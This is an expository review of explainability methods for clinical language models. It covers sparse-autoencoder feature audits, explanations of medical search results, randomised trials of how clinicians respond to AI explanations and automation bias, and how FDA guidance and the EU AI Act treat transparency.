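Here z_j(t) is the value of feature j at token t, g(t) is the gradient of the risk score with respect to that token's hidden state, and the sum runs over all tokens. If a feature has a value of 2 at one token and the gradient along its direction is 0.15, its score is 0.3, and removing it should lower the risk score by about 0.3. This is input × gradient applied to features instead of words. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every feature in the dictionary.

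To check the scores, the researchers removed about 180 features one at a time from each of 30 notes. The scores' rank correlation with the actual change averaged 0.976. They were less accurate about the size of the change, with an average error equal to 38% of the average effect. The scores are so far better suited to ranking features than to stating how much risk each one added. Removing one feature at a time can also understate the importance of redundant features, as deleting single words can.

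### Was CAST tested at another hospital?

Removing formatting features is meant to help a model work where the templates are different, but CAST has not been tested at another hospital. The only test on other data used 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, which come from the same Boston hospital in earlier years. On those notes, CAST without retraining often did better than ordinary fine-tuning on F1 and calibration, but the differences in AUROC were mixed. For Longformer at layer 8, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.222 to 0.331, while AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.843. More than half of the SAEs' training notes also came from MIMIC-III, so this text was not new data for the SAEs.

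Moving to another hospital could also reveal problems in the labels. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* acknowledges that artefact features may carry valid clinical information or correlate with patients' demographics. If one ward uses a particular template and treats more Black patients than other wards, removing the template's features could increase or decrease the model's errors for those patients. The paper recommends testing subgroups separately but reports no such results.

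### Features that change with the random seed

An audit based on SAE features assumes that they reflect the model rather than one training run of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) tested this assumption on a model with 14.5 million parameters that reads coded events, such as drugs, diagnoses and laboratory results, instead of text. The researchers trained the SAE with three random seeds, paired the most similar features across runs, and counted a pair as matching if the cosine between their directions exceeded 0.7.

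At layer 6, only 21% of features matched across all runs. The share was 42% at the input, where many features respond to a single type of event, and 20% near the output. Sainsbury and colleagues cite a figure of about 30% for SAEs on large language models and suggest that their model's small size explains the lower figure. Some features look clinically convincing, such as one that responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators. However, a hospital that retrained the SAE might not find that feature again.

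They also compared SAE features with the original hidden states as inputs to a classifier that predicts death. The table gives the AUROC for each, with a count of coded events as a baseline.

| Patients and events used | SAE features | Hidden states | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, intensive care, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
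| INSPECT, outpatients, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |

SAE features did best only when the classifier used data from the whole stay, including events such as orders for comfort care that nearly reveal the outcome. With only earlier data, the hidden states did as well or better, and in two of the three datasets even event counts beat the SAE features. The outpatient comparison included only 41 deaths, but the gap in MIMIC-IV is large, which means the SAE discarded information that event counts retained.

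Removing features had no clear effect in this model either. The researchers removed features linked to high INR, a measure of slow blood clotting, to see whether the model would stop predicting that the drug warfarin raises INR. All the effects fell within the range produced by removing random features. The researchers also cite work by Modi and colleagues in which SAE-based edits helped MedGemma on a retrieval task but harmed OpenBioLLM, another medical decoder.

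The study provides little evidence about racial bias. For eICU patients recorded as Black, AUROC was 0.911 with SAE features and 0.913 with hidden states, but this group included only 28 deaths. The model had no direct record of race, and the researchers did not compare calibration between groups.

Comparisons on general text also depend on the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe favourable results for SAE classifiers when the baseline was the last token's hidden state. In another study they discuss, the apparent advantage shrank once the competing probe could use all the tokens. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They consider SAEs more useful for discovery, or when a reusable set of features can answer many questions.

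### Tracing a medical search result

Medical search is a promising case for such a set, because doctors ask about far more topics than anyone could train probes for. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) studied search systems that turn each question and each passage into a single vector and rank passages by cosine similarity to the question. Their SAE represents each vector with at most k active features, and an extra training term pulls a question's features towards those of relevant passages. They trained it on CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical texts and 2,000 questions.

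The table shows results for BGE, a general-purpose encoder. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. The MIRIAD and NFCorpus collections were not used in training.

| Version | CURE | MIRIAD | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 53.1 | 77.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE, 64 active features | 57.1 | 68.8 | 31.9 |
| SAE, 256 active features | 60.5 | 73.9 | 35.6 |
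| Same training without sparsity | 61.9 | 75.1 | 36.6 |

The improvement on CURE comes from training on relevance labels, since the version without sparsity improved most. On the other two collections, every trained version did worse than the original vectors. Sparse versions did better than the non-sparse version on three collections of questions from online forums, whose style is furthest from CURE's. A hospital would still need to test the system on its own documents.

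MedGemma named the features using CURE texts. Bouchacourt and Brison then gave a language model each name and description and asked whether the feature would be active on a new text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the features' actual activity on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 on five other collections, so the names only partly generalize to other texts. Five medical experts did much better, correctly classifying 27 of 30 passages when the researchers averaged their answers. But the researchers drew the features for the expert test from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores in a dictionary of 3,072, so the result applies only to the best names. A feature named "pandemic impact", for example, was active on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life.

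The features can still help to diagnose a search error. For a question about which laboratory tests newborns taking retinoids need and how often, the system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The acne passage scored higher on the features for laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance because it repeated those words. The correct passage listed specific blood tests but contained neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring". It scored higher only on the infant-health feature, which was zero for the acne passage. A developer could use this to make the search give more weight to the patient group in the question. The explanation is incomplete, however, because these four features supplied only 35% of the correct passage's similarity to the question.

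## Whether explanations help clinicians and satisfy regulators

A developer can use feature scores like those in the acne example to fix a search system. A doctor who sees an explanation next to a suggested diagnosis needs it to improve the decision about the patient, and that improvement is harder to show.

Researchers can validate an explanation at three levels. They can use deletion tests and interventions to check whether it is faithful to the model's computation. They can check whether it makes sense to an expert, as when a physician rated CAML's passages, a urologist reviewed SUFO's outliers or two raters compared orthopaedic answers. To establish whether it improves decisions, they have to study people making decisions.

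A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful to a clinician. If a mortality model relies on line breaks, a faithful explanation will highlight them, which helps the developer but not a doctor at the bedside. A guideline passage that the model never used can still help a doctor notice a mistake. Even an accurate model may not improve decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

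### Designing a trial

The simplest trial randomises clinicians to see either the model's answer alone or the same answer with an explanation. A third group, working without the model, shows whether the model helps at all. A fourth could see a dummy explanation, such as highlights on random words, to test whether the explanation's content matters or only its presence. Every group that sees the model should get the same answers for the same patients, so that only the explanation differs between them.

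A study can show whether explanations make people accept errors only if some of the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, as it acknowledges, so it could not test this. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* gave physicians 16 vignettes, and the AI's list of ten diagnoses missed the correct one in half of them. That left plenty of errors to study, but few hospitals would use a system that fails so often.

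Wrong answers matter because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

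Accuracy alone can hide this problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two further measures, which they take from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a doctor who was wrong at first switches to the model's correct answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which a doctor who was right at first keeps that answer although the model is wrong. Both should be high. If p is the share of these disagreements in which the model is right, then

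share of correct final answers = p × RAIR + (1 − p) × RSR

Suppose an explanation raises RAIR from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers RSR from 0.8 to 0.5. The share of correct answers then rises from 0.56 to 0.74 if p = 0.8, but falls from 0.68 to 0.62 if p = 0.4. The same explanation could therefore help in one hospital and harm in another, so a trial should report both measures and how often the model was wrong.

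### Heat maps from biased models

The best-known trial tested image models, not language models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 US clinicians vignettes, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some vignettes came with predictions from a standard model, and others with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example against older or obese patients. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

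Without any AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions hurt far more than the standard ones helped. The heat maps did not reliably prevent this harm, since the confidence interval for their benefit with a biased model ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points.

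A smaller imaging study also found little benefit from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Neither study shows how doctors respond to highlighted words or written reasons.

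### Written reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a language model, GPT-4. They randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases, each with a short description and a scan. The first group worked without GPT-4. The second saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

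| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

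Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning outperformed those who saw only its diagnosis by 7.2 points (P = 0.040). The reasoning mainly made them more willing to follow correct advice. Both groups followed wrong advice about equally often, so this comparison does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which is hard to explain if they were checking it.

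Part of the gain may also come from differences in GPT-4's own accuracy. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and one extra correct answer can raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points. A regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning. But reasoning had no significant effect on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, with accuracy of 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 89.6% with a diagnosis only. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the support made the most difference.

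A more accurate model than GPT-4 might change which format works best. Another reason for caution comes from *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a stepwise study of physicians. After physicians saw a biased answer from a language model, their own answers tended not to improve or to get worse, and showing them the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce this effect. The size of the effect is unknown because the confidence intervals are so wide, with odds ratios from about 7 to 6,900.

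### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues studied citations using their system CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then has a language model answer with links to its sources. For the trial they used the open model Llama-4 Scout. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then revise their own answer.

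The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The next table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| First answers | Final answer | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | Physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
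| CORA wrong, physician right | Physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The net result was still positive because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in that column. At these rates, losses would outnumber gains only if CORA were right in fewer than 46% of such disagreements. A hospital with a good model could therefore see better average accuracy while its doctors lost most of their ability to catch the model's remaining errors.

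The trial does not show that citations caused this, since every physician saw them. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may also read its sources generously, despite the instruction to judge support separately. With only 23 cases, the confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. Usually, only a small share of cases have a doctor who is right and a good model that is wrong, so a trial needs many more decisions to estimate RSR precisely than to measure accuracy.

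Like the passages that Gemini found for PLM-ICD's codes, CORA's citations need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### The trials that are missing

There seem to be no published trials of clinicians using a probe's warnings, or highlighted words or uncertainty flags from a clinical language model. The nearest evidence is a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues. *Reverse Probing* (2026), which estimates uncertainty token by token in clinical text, reports that the study found plain-language explanations helped clinical decisions more than raw SHAP scores did.

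A trial of probe warnings would have to measure whether doctors catch the errors in answers without a warning. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and the probe flagged 294 answers, including 37 of the wrong ones. Suppose a doctor who checks all 1,000 answers catches 30 of the errors. If the same doctor checks only the flagged answers, the probe helps only if the doctor catches more than 30 of those 37 errors (81%). The time saved might make that possible, but it would take a trial to find out.

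Similarity measures are less suited to a bedside trial because they compare models rather than explain a patient's result. Researchers could instead test whether these measures help a hospital choose between encoders or notice that an update has made a model worse.

### Can an explanation justify one decision?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. An explanation computed after the prediction only approximates the model, and a doctor cannot tell whether the approximation is accurate for that patient.

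Even an accurate explanation leaves the doctor to infer what the model responded to. A heat map can mark part of a chest X-ray without showing whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or the texture of the image. A doctor who expects pneumonia will probably assume the model responded to a sign of it. Highlighting a word such as "naloxone" likewise doesn't show why the word affected the model's output.

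Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend relying on thorough model validation and using explanations to study the model's overall behaviour. *An Exploratory Study*, a pilot test of language models on urological images, cites the trial by Jabbour and colleagues and draws a similar lesson about bias. It calls for validation in the intended population, tests in subgroups chosen in advance, and monitoring after deployment.

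Validation describes average performance, so a doctor using a model that is right for 90% of patients must still work out whether this patient is among the other 10%. An explanation can help with this only if it looks different when the model is wrong. The heat maps evidently did not differ enough to protect clinicians from biased models. CORA's sources gave some indication of whether an answer was right, since its answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most raters saw a supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

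A better reply is that an explanation can direct a doctor to evidence without having to justify anything itself. A medical coder who sees "peptic ulcer disease" highlighted can read the sentence and decide whether the code is correct, however the model chose it. The argument of Ghassemi and colleagues has much less force here, but it remains strong for a predicted risk of death, which no sentence in the note can settle. The reply also assumes that people check the evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that errors become harder to resist as checking gets harder, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias.

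### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The law exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

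The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January. To meet the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the required inputs, and how to obtain them
- a plain-language description of how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the patient, and anything unknown, such as missing inputs.

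These are recommendations, and developers may use another approach that achieves the same result. But software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because the FDA believes a professional would not have time to review the basis for the software's advice. The FDA also cites automation bias, which includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. The second error is the risk with answers that a probe does not flag.

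Under FDA rules, a sepsis alarm is a device, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a comparable long-term risk score that meets the other criteria. By analogy, it might not enforce them against a 30-day mortality score based on notes, but it probably would against an alert for an overdose in progress. Software that advises patients directly is also a device.

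The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records a public meeting in March 2026 at which an official confirmed that software based on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. Developers may need usability tests to show this, but the official had no specific tests to recommend.

The fourth criterion does not require access to hidden states or weights, and the FDA applies it whether or not the software is proprietary. In its guidance, the FDA does value a clear account of how the software's logic applied to the patient, such as which facts matched which guideline criteria. Rule-based software can easily provide this. A language model could generate a similar account with citations, but the guidance includes no test of whether the account is faithful to how the model reached its answer. The results for CORA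 suggest that doctors may accept such an account too readily when the answer is wrong.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 13* of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to understand their outputs and use them appropriately. They must come with clear instructions that cover the provider and the system's intended purpose, capabilities, limitations, accuracy and robustness.

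These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Standalone high-risk systems include those for triaging emergency patients, so two clinical language models in one hospital could have different deadlines.

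The rules for medical software may change again after the change in dates. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would simplify the rules for medical devices and amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which determines how the high-risk duties apply to devices.

Article 13 does not require any particular method of explanation, such as probes, attribution or sparse autoencoders. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, suggests explainability techniques as one way to help meet it. The article also does not give hospitals a right to inspect a model's hidden states, so a provider could keep its model closed and still comply if its instructions and outputs are clear enough. A hospital that wants to examine the model itself would have to choose an open one or negotiate access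 in its contract.
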